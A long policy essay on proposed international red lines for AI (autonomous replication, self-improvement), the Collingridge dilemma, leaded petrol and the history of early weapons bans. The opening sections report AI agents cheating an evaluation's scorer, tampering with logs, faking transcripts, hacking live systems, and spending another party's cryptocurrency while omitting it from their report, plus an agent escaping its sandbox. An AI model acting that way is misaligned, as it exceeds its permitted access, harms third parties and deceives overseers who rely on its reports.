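The best-documented case of agents acting without instructions occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, running each agent in its own sandbox. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

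From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze) reports that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in all. Their motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had to infer this partly from the agents' own transcripts, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake.

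The test rewarded hacking in general, and LeCun's comment that the agents did what people asked is true only to that extent. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face or to coordinate. The incident therefore shows that agents can work together for days on an unauthorised plan against a real company. One of the investigators called it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

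But the agents were trying to get a better score, and OpenAI had started all 1,200 of them, so the incident is not evidence that they aimed to survive or spread. A ban on autonomous replication would not have covered their conduct, because they caused this much trouble without copying themselves.

In other incidents, hacking was not part of the task. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI models assigned to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. It also reports that another model, lacking funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Researchers also found attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan,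 2026). In December 2025, scientists linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

Agents have broken into real systems and acquired resources without being told to, and other agents have copied themselves when instructed, but no published case combines the two. Since most of these agents were trying to finish a task, unprompted replication would probably first appear where an extra copy helped with the task.

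### How the forecast has held up

The forecast that the Global Call cited (late 2025 at the earliest, with a median of 2027) has been reasonably accurate so far, although that judgment depends on what counts as spreading on the internet.

If a test on rented machines counts, the ability arrived by May 2026, after the earliest date and before the median. A commercial model may already have had a weak form of it when the Call appeared, while critics could still say that nobody had demonstrated it. Opus 4 had been on sale for four months by then, and it succeeded in two of Palisade's 36 runs, although Palisade ran its tests later and gave Opus 4 a newer model to copy. Governments that wait for a published demonstration may therefore act only after the ability exists.

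If the forecast means sustained spread across computers whose owners object, nobody has shown that ability, and the median date has not arrived. Either way, the forecast was plausible. It was also broad enough to be hard to get badly wrong in the first year, so its success is weak evidence that the same experts could predict when something less similar to existing software, such as fully automated AI research, will arrive.

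### How far has self-improvement gone?

Recursive self-improvement has no equivalent of Palisade's chain. The best public evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The number of lines each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and rose faster in 2026.

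Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement more strictly, as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor autonomously. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the company said in June that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the company also warned it might come sooner than expected.

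The share of code is a poor measure of how close that point is. If writing code takes up half the time in a research project and AI reduces that time to nothing, the project goes twice as fast, and people still do everything else. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress, so Anthropic's figures don't resolve Thorstad's objection about diminishing returns.

The rest of the work includes what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In June, Anthropic named research taste and alignment as the hardest parts for AI. That assessment may already be out of date, because the company also said that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would have nearly tripled by December.

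The replication studies found milder kinds of self-improvement. Guan's worm rewrote parts of its own code several times after a failed attempt. In Anthropic's October study, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Neither system trained a better model. But the Global Call's example would ban systems capable of "significantly improving themselves", and a critic could reasonably ask whether a file of useful notes would count.

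### Which red lines are still pre-emptive?

Some of the Global Call's examples, such as social scoring, mass surveillance and chatbots that pretend to be human, existed before the campaign began, so nobody can call a ban on them premature for lack of a working example. The other examples do not fully exist yet, and what is missing varies.

| Proposed red line | State in December 2026 | Does "it does not exist yet" still hold? |
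|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Shown in tests, on instruction and against weak targets | No for the capability, yes for uncontrolled spread |
| Self-improvement without human authorisation | AI writes most of the code at one leading company, but people still direct the research | Only for a full cycle without people |
| AI that people cannot switch off after losing control | A loose replicator might qualify, but nobody has found one | Yes |
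| Release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Agents have broken into live websites and a software platform | Partly, since these were not hardened infrastructure |
| AI control of nuclear launch | The technology is close at hand, but no state is known to use it this way | Only for the practice |

The premise that these capabilities do not yet exist is strongest for AI that nobody can switch off and for research that runs without people. On replication, critics can still say that no AI system has spread across the internet against its owners' wishes, but that is a much narrower claim than the one they could make in 2024. It is also a poor test of when to act, because a government that waited until the claim was false would act only after the event the ban is meant to prevent.

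## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and whom does it favour?

Governments face the same problem of timing with many other technologies. Its best-known form is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can easily control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

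One of Collingridge's examples was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been simple, but nobody could have predicted how they would pollute the air. By the time everyone could see the problem, decades later, change had become difficult.

Early research can't remove this ignorance, because a technology's effects depend on what people later do with it. An engineer in 1908 could have measured the fumes from one exhaust pipe, but smog depended on how many people would buy cars and where they would drive them. Control becomes slow later because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to the new one, so changing it means changing them too. Companies have also invested in it, and customers have formed habits around it.

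### How cars came to depend on lead

Collingridge used lead in petrol as an example of entrenchment. McEvoy's *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), a doctoral thesis he supervised, sets out the engineering. Petrol engines can suffer from knock, in which some of the fuel ignites too soon and damages the engine. A cheap lead additive that prevented knock went on sale in 1923. Carmakers could then get more power from a light engine by designing it to compress the fuel harder.

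By the 1970s, most European cars needed petrol with an octane rating (a measure of resistance to knock) of 99. Refineries normally reached only 93 to 95 and added lead to make up the difference. They could have done without lead, but only by using more crude oil and energy. McEvoy thought that simply cutting off the supply of lead could be catastrophic for British road transport.

Scientists still disagreed about the harm. Some studies linked everyday exposure to lower intelligence and behavioural problems in children, but McEvoy found none of them conclusive. He also warned that waiting for proof might allow irreversible damage. Since nobody could calculate the benefit of acting, he compared what six ways of cutting emissions would each cost for a given reduction in the lead in people's blood. A government could then treat the cost of a cheap one as an insurance premium. This partly answers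 the argument from evidence, because a government can estimate the cost of a precaution even when it cannot estimate the benefit.

People also knew more about the dangers early on than the dilemma suggests. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes warnings from the 1920s, before most drivers had bought leaded petrol. In 1922, a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably settle on busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors, assured officials that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". About a dozen workers died making the lead additive, and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. An equally effective alcohol additive was available.

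Even so, the Public Health Service decided in 1926 that it had no good reason to prohibit leaded petrol. For decades afterwards, nearly all the research came from the industry and scientists it sponsored. The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years after the warnings.

Companies have little reason to look for harm if a rule lets them sell a product until somebody proves it harmful. AI developers could also have little reason to look. This makes AI Safety Connect's complaint more serious, since it says that developers measure and judge their own limits.

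### What each side takes from the dilemma

Critics of early bans rely on the argument that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on. LeCun uses the jet airliner to make the same point that Collingridge made with the car. Proponents of red lines want agreement before a capability arrives, which makes sense only if entrenchment will make it harder to control afterwards.

Each side also has to address the half of the dilemma that the other relies on. Critics have to explain why later control would still be practical, which is difficult for recursive self-improvement. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a limit on using AI to build AI would disrupt the company far more than it would have in 2024. Proponents have to show that they know enough to choose the right target, which is easier for replication since the 2026 tests than it was in 2024.

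Thierer treats the dilemma as another version of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law. In 2009 the writer Larry Downes described that problem as technology changing exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In Thierer's view, Collingridge's version also implies a solution, which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young.

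The Collingridge dilemma is different from the pacing problem. A legislature that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to forbid about cars, and in 1979 it still could not have banned leaded petrol overnight without stranding drivers. Collingridge also did not propose pre-emptive control as the solution.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

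Collingridge expected predictions to keep failing, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. He called a decision corrigible if a mistake in it would be quick and cheap to discover, would do little damage, and would be cheap to fix.

Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to go on looking for errors after a decision. He distrusted projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power, because they are slow and expensive to change. He also thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice.

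This advice does not fully support either side. Collingridge rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if the evidence fully justifies it, so a critic who demands proof before any ban cannot claim his support. But a permanent ban based on a confident forecast would also go against his advice, because it could not be reversed if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

If a ban on developing autonomous replication were a mistake, governments might never find out, because the ban would stop the work that would show the capability to be harmless or useful. They could reduce this problem by allowing tests in sealed laboratories. The mistake would probably do little harm, since few businesses need AI systems that copy themselves without permission. It would do more harm if the wording also covered the ordinary skill of moving and installing software. Correcting the mistake would require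 governments to agree to change the treaty, which could take years, but developers could then resume the work.

If permitting the capability is the mistake, governments might notice an escaped replicator within days, but by then its copies could be running in many countries on machines that no single authority controls. Governments can repeal a mistaken ban, but defenders may be unable to remove every copy of a replicator. Collingridge's standard therefore favours a ban on replication, provided that the ban allows contained tests and governments can revise it.

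The standard gives less support to a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. Developers can automate research in small steps and check the results of each, which is how Collingridge wanted people to proceed. This works only while people can find the errors in one generation of systems before the next one arrives. His advice therefore supports mandatory checks and a limit on how fast developers proceed, and it would support a halt if people could no longer find the errors in time.

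Croy objects that nobody can apply this standard without the predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. Flexibility costs money, and how much of it a developer should buy depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Croy argues that a developer in complete ignorance has no reason to prefer one path to another.

Collingridge replied that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This is partly right for replication, since anyone can see that copies on other people's machines are harder to withdraw than a program on one server. But Croy is right that a government can't work out from this how much useful research to give up, because that depends on how likely and how harmful an escape would be.

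### A tendency with exceptions

The dilemma does not always hold. The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that knowledge and control often conflict, but that experience has disproved the claim that societies can never have enough of both. He points out that a new technology need not bring a new kind of danger. Most of the big successes in managing environmental and safety risks over the previous 40 years involved energy use or pollutants that scientists already understood. The most contentious environmental cases involved harm caused in ways that nobody had recognised before.

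Midgley's career provides an example of each. When he put lead in petrol, physicians had known for centuries that it was poisonous. He later invented CFCs, and scientists did not discover until the 1970s that these could destroy the ozone layer. There was therefore good evidence for banning leaded petrol in 1925, but a ban on CFCs when he invented them would have been a guess.

Autonomous replication is closer to the lead case, because computer worms spread long before language models existed and security engineers already know a good deal about how unwanted copies travel and what damage they do. The most feared outcome of recursive self-improvement depends on a runaway process that nobody has observed, which makes it closer to the CFC case.

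Some technologies are also easier to control than others. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, but Parson judges its safety record a remarkable success, despite the Chernobyl disaster. Experts could not fully calculate the risks of an accident, but competent organisations ran a fairly small number of plants, which let them build in several layers of protection. Companies that train advanced AI models in a few large data centres could build in similar protections. They would lose much of this control if they published a model's weights, because anyone could then run it elsewhere.

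Even so, Parson lists AI among the technologies that are hard to manage, because the name covers so many different activities. He warns that controls on such a loosely defined field could be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. He still favours early restrictions where waiting could lead to serious harm, as long as regulators can tighten, loosen or redraw them as they learn. He acknowledges that this would shift power from elected bodies to technical ones. His position gives critics a good reason to oppose a vague ban on "dangerous AI", but not a ban on a specific, well-understood danger.

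Late control can also work. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied American oil refineries from 1971 to 1995, while the government was forcing them to remove lead from petrol. They found evidence that tradable permits encouraged refineries to adopt new technology more efficiently. Needleman and Gee report that the amount of lead in children's blood fell quickly as lead disappeared from petrol. But entrenchment had delayed control, which left children exposed for longer, and most of the damage to them was permanent.

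Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the way Collingridge framed the problem. They note that he never said exactly what counts as "early" or "late", and they think he relied too much on a picture of outsiders trying to steer a technology whose consequences they cannot foresee. Researchers are participants as well, and their purposes are often clear from the start. If a laboratory sets out to automate AI research, for example, governments can ask whether they want the project to succeed, even if nobody yet knows all its effects. But Liebert and Schmidt also warn that Collingridge's own criteria, taken seriously, could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

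Genus and Stirling identify two weaknesses in Collingridge's remedy. He wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions about it, but he did not say how to identify them or give them influence over powerful companies and governments. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems that require fast, large-scale change, such as global warming. The same difficulty arises with AI if capabilities improve faster than people can learn from each step. Collingridge saw that competition between companies or countries makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving one technology and stop exploring alternatives.

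### The evidence dilemma

In AI policy, the best-known version of the problem comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by about 100 experts. The January 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in capabilities could even make it impossible to reduce the harm. The February 2026 edition returned to the dilemma and warned that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

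Collingridge thought that waiting would make control slower and more expensive, as it did with leaded petrol, while the evidence dilemma includes the possibility that waiting will make control impossible. The 2026 warning also applies the idea of entrenchment to rules. Companies that have paid to comply with a poor rule may defend it against a better one, especially if it keeps out competitors.

The 2025 edition described two ways to ease the problem. Some early-warning schemes trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and other schemes require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. An early-warning scheme works only if somebody looks for the evidence in time. A model with a weak form of the replication ability may have been on sale for a year before Palisade published its demonstration.

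## Are weapons easier to prohibit before armies and industries invest in them?

Governments have several times banned a weapon before any army depended on it, so the history of arms control can be used to test Collingridge's idea of entrenchment. If he was right, such bans should be easier to agree on than later ones, and the campaigners for AI red lines are right to hurry. The history partly supports them, but it also supports the less encouraging explanation that governments readily give up weapons they don't much want.

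### Why an early ban should be easier

An army that has bought a weapon has spent money it cannot get back, trained people to use the weapon, and written doctrine (official guidance on how to fight) that relies on it. The manufacturer wants more orders, and the branch of the armed forces that operates the weapon will defend it when budgets are tight. A government that agrees to a ban before any of this happens gives up only a weapon it might have had. It may also not know whether its own forces or a rival's would gain more from the weapon, so it may prefer that nobody has it.

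*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), a survey of attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity, agrees that early bans can be easier because no army relies on the weapon and no officials have a stake in defending it. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the law professor Sean Watts (2015) similarly lists wide deployment as one of the traits that make a weapon hard to regulate. But he found that novelty alone had no consistent effect, since states tried to regulate bombing from the air when it was new but resisted rules on new submarines.

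The record is mixed partly because uncertainty can also make governments hold on to a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states may refuse to give up a weapon before they know its value. States may also fail to grasp how horrible a weapon is until somebody uses it, as happened with poison gas, so an early campaign cannot cite any victims.

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the American naval officer Alfred Mahan argued against a proposed ban on shells filled with poison gas. He said that nobody had developed such shells yet, so nobody could prove that they were inhumane or unnecessarily cruel. This was almost the same as today's prematurity objection. Mahan also observed that people had always called new weapons barbarous but that armies had "nevertheless eventually" adopted them, a remark Watts uses to open his article. The United States refused to sign the gas declaration,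 though most of the other powers signed it.

### Seven early bans

The table covers seven prohibitions that governments adopted before the weapon was in wide use. Some came earlier than others. Russia already had exploding bullets in 1868, and American forces had already tried to change the weather over Southeast Asia before the 1977 treaty.

| Ban | What existed | Who had invested | Terms | Outcome |
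|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets (1868) | Bullets that exploded on hitting a person | Russia had developed them, and Britain wanted to keep the option for colonial wars | No explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams in wars between the parties | Largely held on land, but airmen used such bullets in the First World War |
| Bombing from balloons (1899) | Balloons too inaccurate to be of much use | Hardly anyone | No dropping of projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years | Lapsed, and leading air powers opposed renewal in 1907 |
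| Gas projectiles (1899) | No gas shells | No army | No projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Long-range missiles and satellites, but no nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | The United States and the Soviet Union, heavily, in rockets | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | No known breach |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Submarines with nuclear missiles, but no known launchers on the seabed | The nuclear powers, in submarines | No weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | No known breach |
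| Environmental modification (1977) | Cloud seeding | The United States, on a small scale | No hostile use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | No established breach |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Prototypes and two models advertised for sale | The United States, which cancelled its programme, and a few manufacturers | No lasers designed to blind people permanently | 110 parties by July 2024, and armies have not adopted them |

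The balloon ban is the best evidence that governments become less willing to prohibit a weapon once they have invested in it, because they had to decide the same question twice. In 1899, bombing from a balloon was so inaccurate that most delegates were willing to forgo it. They set the ban to expire on a fixed date unless renewed, because they expected somebody to build a more accurate, steerable balloon soon. By 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics, and they opposed an extension. Four years later, an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya.

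Britain moved in the opposite direction. It rejected the ban in 1899, when one of its leading generals hoped that bombs dropped from balloons could make up for its small army. It supported renewal in 1907 because it now feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. All four countries were therefore responding to a clearer view of who would gain from air power, as well as to the money they had spent. A ban was possible in 1899 because nobody had that view yet.

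The gas declaration had no expiry date, but it failed anyway. It banned only gas projectiles, and in April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders upwind of the French lines. Critics of early bans can fairly cite this as a clear example of a rule drawn too narrowly, but the wording was not the main reason the declaration failed. Both sides soon fired gas shells too, which it plainly forbade. A better definition would have removed Germany's excuse, but it probably would not have prevented the use of gas.

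The three Cold War treaties have lasted much longer. The Outer Space Treaty is especially relevant to AI because the two superpowers had already spent enormous sums on the underlying technology. They kept their rockets but agreed not to use them to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later fielded a missile that carried its warhead along part of an orbit, and the United States accepted that this did not break the treaty because the warhead never completed a full orbit. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to station in orbit and use against satellites. Russia denied it. If the officials were right, the treaty came under strain once Russia found a use for a nuclear weapon in orbit.

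### What the laser campaign had to wait for

Campaigners cite the ban on blinding lasers more than any other precedent. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986 at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which then joined their campaign. For years they made little progress because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC tried to make the danger vivid by comparing future victims to the soldiers blinded by gas in 1918.

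The campaign got help in early 1995, when manufacturers advertised two lasers that an army could use to blind people. Officials who had expected such weapons only in the distant future began to take notice. The US Department of Defense cancelled its own programme shortly before the next talks. In October, states adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 110 parties to the protocol as of July 2024.

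The protocol covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It leaves out accidental injuries from lasers with other purposes, such as measuring distance, and permits "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrowness helps explain why the ban has worked so well, since armies can stop an enemy soldier with a dazzler and lose little by giving up the crueller version. They recommend the same approach for other new technologies, because a rule about what a weapon is intended to do is more likely to survive than one about technical details, which nobody can predict.

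The campaign succeeded nine years after it began, when the weapon was about to arrive. In *New Blog post*, Renic supports pre-emptive regulation but thinks the best opportunity comes when a weapon reaches "viability", meaning that people expect a battle-ready version soon. Before then, few governments will listen, and afterwards armies will have something to protect.

Autonomous replication now seems to be near that moment. Researchers have demonstrated it in tests, and no company or army is known to depend on it. Critics who said in 2024 that governments would not agree to ban something so remote may have been right about the politics. But the laser campaign could use its opportunity in 1995 only because the ICRC had spent years convening experts, collecting evidence and drafting wording. A government that waited until the weapons were on sale to start this work would have had only a few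 months to finish it.

### Can a flawed early ban still be useful?

Even an imperfect ban can make the next one easier, as happened with bullets. In the 1890s, Britain began to make dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body instead of exploding. The British government pointed out that the 1868 declaration did not cover them. Its opponents replied that the new bullets violated the spirit of the declaration, and the Hague conference of 1899 banned them. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, partly because of the damage to its reputation.

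Scharre and Lamberth find the same pattern elsewhere and call arms control "path-dependent", meaning that successful rules tend to build on earlier ones. They are less impressed by the foresight of the delegates who banned expanding bullets in 1899. These bullets became normal for police forces and for self-defence, but soldiers still may not use them against an enemy.

After the 1899 gas declaration, states banned the use of gas in war in 1925 and the weapons themselves in 1993. The 1993 convention defined the weapons by their purpose, which closed the gap that had left gas cylinders outside the declaration. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and the full ban took 94 years, though the later treaties are a reason to call the declaration a useful first step. Governments got a second attempt because they could lock up and destroy their stocks of gas, which they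 might not be able to do with an escaped replicator.

### Autonomous weapons

The longest recent argument about whether a weapons ban is premature concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It has taken place in the CCW, the same forum that banned blinding lasers. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, and more than 80 states attended a meeting the following year.

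In 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged those states to repeat what they had done with lasers. It said that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" but were "years, not decades, away". *The Killer Robots Are Here*, by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), argued that nobody had yet coherently defined autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the law of war. Under the definition she proposed, armed forces already had autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Crootof disagreed about whether a ban would be pre-emptive because they meant different things by autonomous weapons.

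Later that year, Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, complained that the campaigners had overlooked "crucial distinctions" between the two cases. She thinks, in Scharre and Lamberth's summary, that a ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clear, and if armies have other ways to achieve what the weapon does. A blinding laser is one device with one effect, whereas autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a ship, and it may let a weapon keep working when an enemy jams its radio link.

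Several governments answered the campaigners with the prematurity objection. In a 2017 working paper, Russia acknowledged that states had banned future weapons before, but argued that the lack of working examples was a central problem for the discussion and that people understood autonomous weapons too roughly to prohibit them. The United States also called negotiations premature. Watts (2016) predicted in *Autonomous weapons* that states were unlikely to accept a specific treaty soon, chiefly because they did not yet know how effective the weapons would be.

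Other states thought time was running out. Brazil's delegate spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity", and Chile's asked the others to act "today", according to ICRC (2019). Meanwhile, armies kept investing. In 2023, the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Both sides of the war in Ukraine began to use drones that could follow a target without an operator.

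By 2026, nobody could plausibly say that the weapons did not exist. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* described them in June as "already a reality". In August, the heads of the UN and the ICRC said that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

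### What the 2026 review conference decided

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, a scheduled meeting to examine how a treaty works and whether it is still adequate. Supporters of a ban arrived with a plan for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the main committees, had proposed it. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

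Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons did not get a mandate to negotiate one. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block one, and Russia and the United States opposed the mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The parties will not decide whether the instrument should be binding until it has been drafted.

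*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a detailed account openly sympathetic to the treaty's supporters, describes how delegates spent most of a night choosing the verb for the experts' task. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, under the draft, the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

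Treaty supporters disagreed about how bad this was. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the result, and Løvold concluded that states would have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. JURIST reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

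By then the opponents had changed their reasons. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Neither argument depends on the weapons being hypothetical. The major powers went from objecting that it was too early for a ban to objecting that no ban was needed, and they never thought the time was right in between.

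This history suggests that agreement does not necessarily become easier once a capability exists and people understand it. It does not prove that an earlier ban was possible, since Russia and the United States were reluctant from the beginning, and Watts foresaw failure when there was far less investment to protect. The consensus rule cannot fully explain the failure, because the same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, although by then the American government had decided that it could do without them.

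### Were the banned weapons simply not worth having?

That decision points to selection as the main rival explanation for the success of early bans. Armies do not invest in weapons that look useless, and such weapons are also easy to ban. Early bans would then last longer than others even if the timing had no effect.

Much of the literature supports this explanation. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Watts and Crootof both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states will restrict it. Scharre and Lamberth agree, and argue that states have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

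The seven early bans fit this pattern well. Wherever the ban lasted, armies had an alternative that worked about as well or better. A missile on land is easier to maintain and control than one in orbit, a submarine can move and hide, unlike a launcher on the seabed, and a dazzler stops a soldier without permanently blinding him. States adopted the bans on aerial bombing and gas just as early, but those two failed. Armies had no such substitute for aerial bombing, and gas seemed to offer a way through the trenches.

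Bans adopted after armies had already invested in a weapon also weaken the idea that investment is decisive. Several countries had large stocks of chemical weapons when they agreed to abolish them in 1993, and by 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Most countries gave up anti-personnel landmines after 1997, although armies had relied on them for decades. The United States, Russia and China kept theirs. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because the threat from Russia had made the weapon valuable to them again.

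Still, selection does not explain everything. Scharre and Lamberth call it "oversimplified" to suppose that states can never ban a useful weapon. Most armies have stopped using gas, even though it forces the enemy to fight in masks that make it harder to see, breathe and aim. One reason is fear of retaliation. During the Second World War, Germany used gas extensively but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

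A weapon's usefulness also depends partly on investment. Balloons were nearly worthless as bombers in 1899, and aircraft became valuable because governments spent money improving them. If states had stopped that work, historians might now list aerial bombing among the weapons that nobody wanted. Nobody knows how useful blinding lasers would be after 30 years of development, because the ban helped to prevent that development. A successful early ban therefore tends to make its target look worthless afterwards, which makes the selection argument seem stronger than it is.

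Seven cases are too few to measure how much of the success came from timing. The most reasonable reading is that an early start helps when a weapon's value is modest or unclear, but won't hold back a weapon that a major power expects to be decisive.

That reading has different implications for the two disputed AI capabilities. A government would gain little from an AI system that copied itself without permission and could not be recalled, just as an army gains little from gas that blows back over its own trenches. Intelligence agencies might want worms that spread on command, so a ban that also covered those would meet more resistance. Recursive self-improvement looks more like air power in 1907, since the leading companies and countries may each expect to benefit from achieving it first. Selection is therefore a serious reason to doubt that a complete ban on self-improvement would succeed.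 It does not support waiting, though, because the expected benefit will probably look larger as the systems improve.

### A capability without a programme to cancel

In 1995, the US Department of Defense could end its work on blinding lasers by cancelling a programme. An AI model's ability to replicate can develop without a dedicated programme, because it depends largely on ordinary software skill and can be a by-product of general training. Companies have already invested heavily in that training, so the ability would not be easy to give up, even though there is no replication industry.

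The economic stakes also differ. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI as harder to coordinate on most of them. Chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and difficult to control, which reduced the incentive to develop them. AI is valuable to companies as well as armies, so commercial competition would drive its development even if armies agreed to hold back. The paper's ratings are qualitative judgments, and they apply to AI in general, which none of the proposed red lines would forbid.

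Scharre and Lamberth liken a rule of "no AI" to nineteenth-century states deciding on "no industrialization", which would have been hopeless. Yet those states did restrict particular products of industry, and they could easily define a submarine or an aeroplane. Similarly, large investment in rockets did not prevent the Outer Space Treaty.

A developer cannot leave out a by-product of training as easily as an engineer can leave a bomb off a rocket, because the bomb is a separate part. A ban would therefore have to impose other duties on developers, such as testing each model for the ability, securing its weights and restricting the release of models that have it. These duties would add costs to products that companies had already paid to develop, so the companies would have a reason to resist from the start.

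Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI than with launchers on the seabed, which are visible. Scharre and Lamberth note that two machines can look identical but run quite different software. A government could also change the software after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might monitor advanced chips instead, since these are physical and come from a few factories. That would help with the largest models, but less with small ones that run on ordinary hardware.

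Arms control is easier when few parties have to agree. Delaying a ban makes agreement harder, because each further release of a capable open-weight model adds to the number of people who would have to cooperate. No treaty can recall models that have already been released, such as the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests.

The proposed red line on nuclear launch avoids most of these problems. Training a general-purpose model does not connect it to a missile, so a government can still decide not to build that connection, as governments decided not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. But its rivals could not easily check, because they cannot see the software inside its command centres.

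## What happened to limits on biology that were set before the science arrived?

Governments have also limited civilian science before anyone could reach the limit, and the best-documented cases are in biology. These limits applied to doctors and researchers who wanted to do the work, so they are harder to dismiss as bans on something nobody valued.

### The 14-day limit on growing embryos

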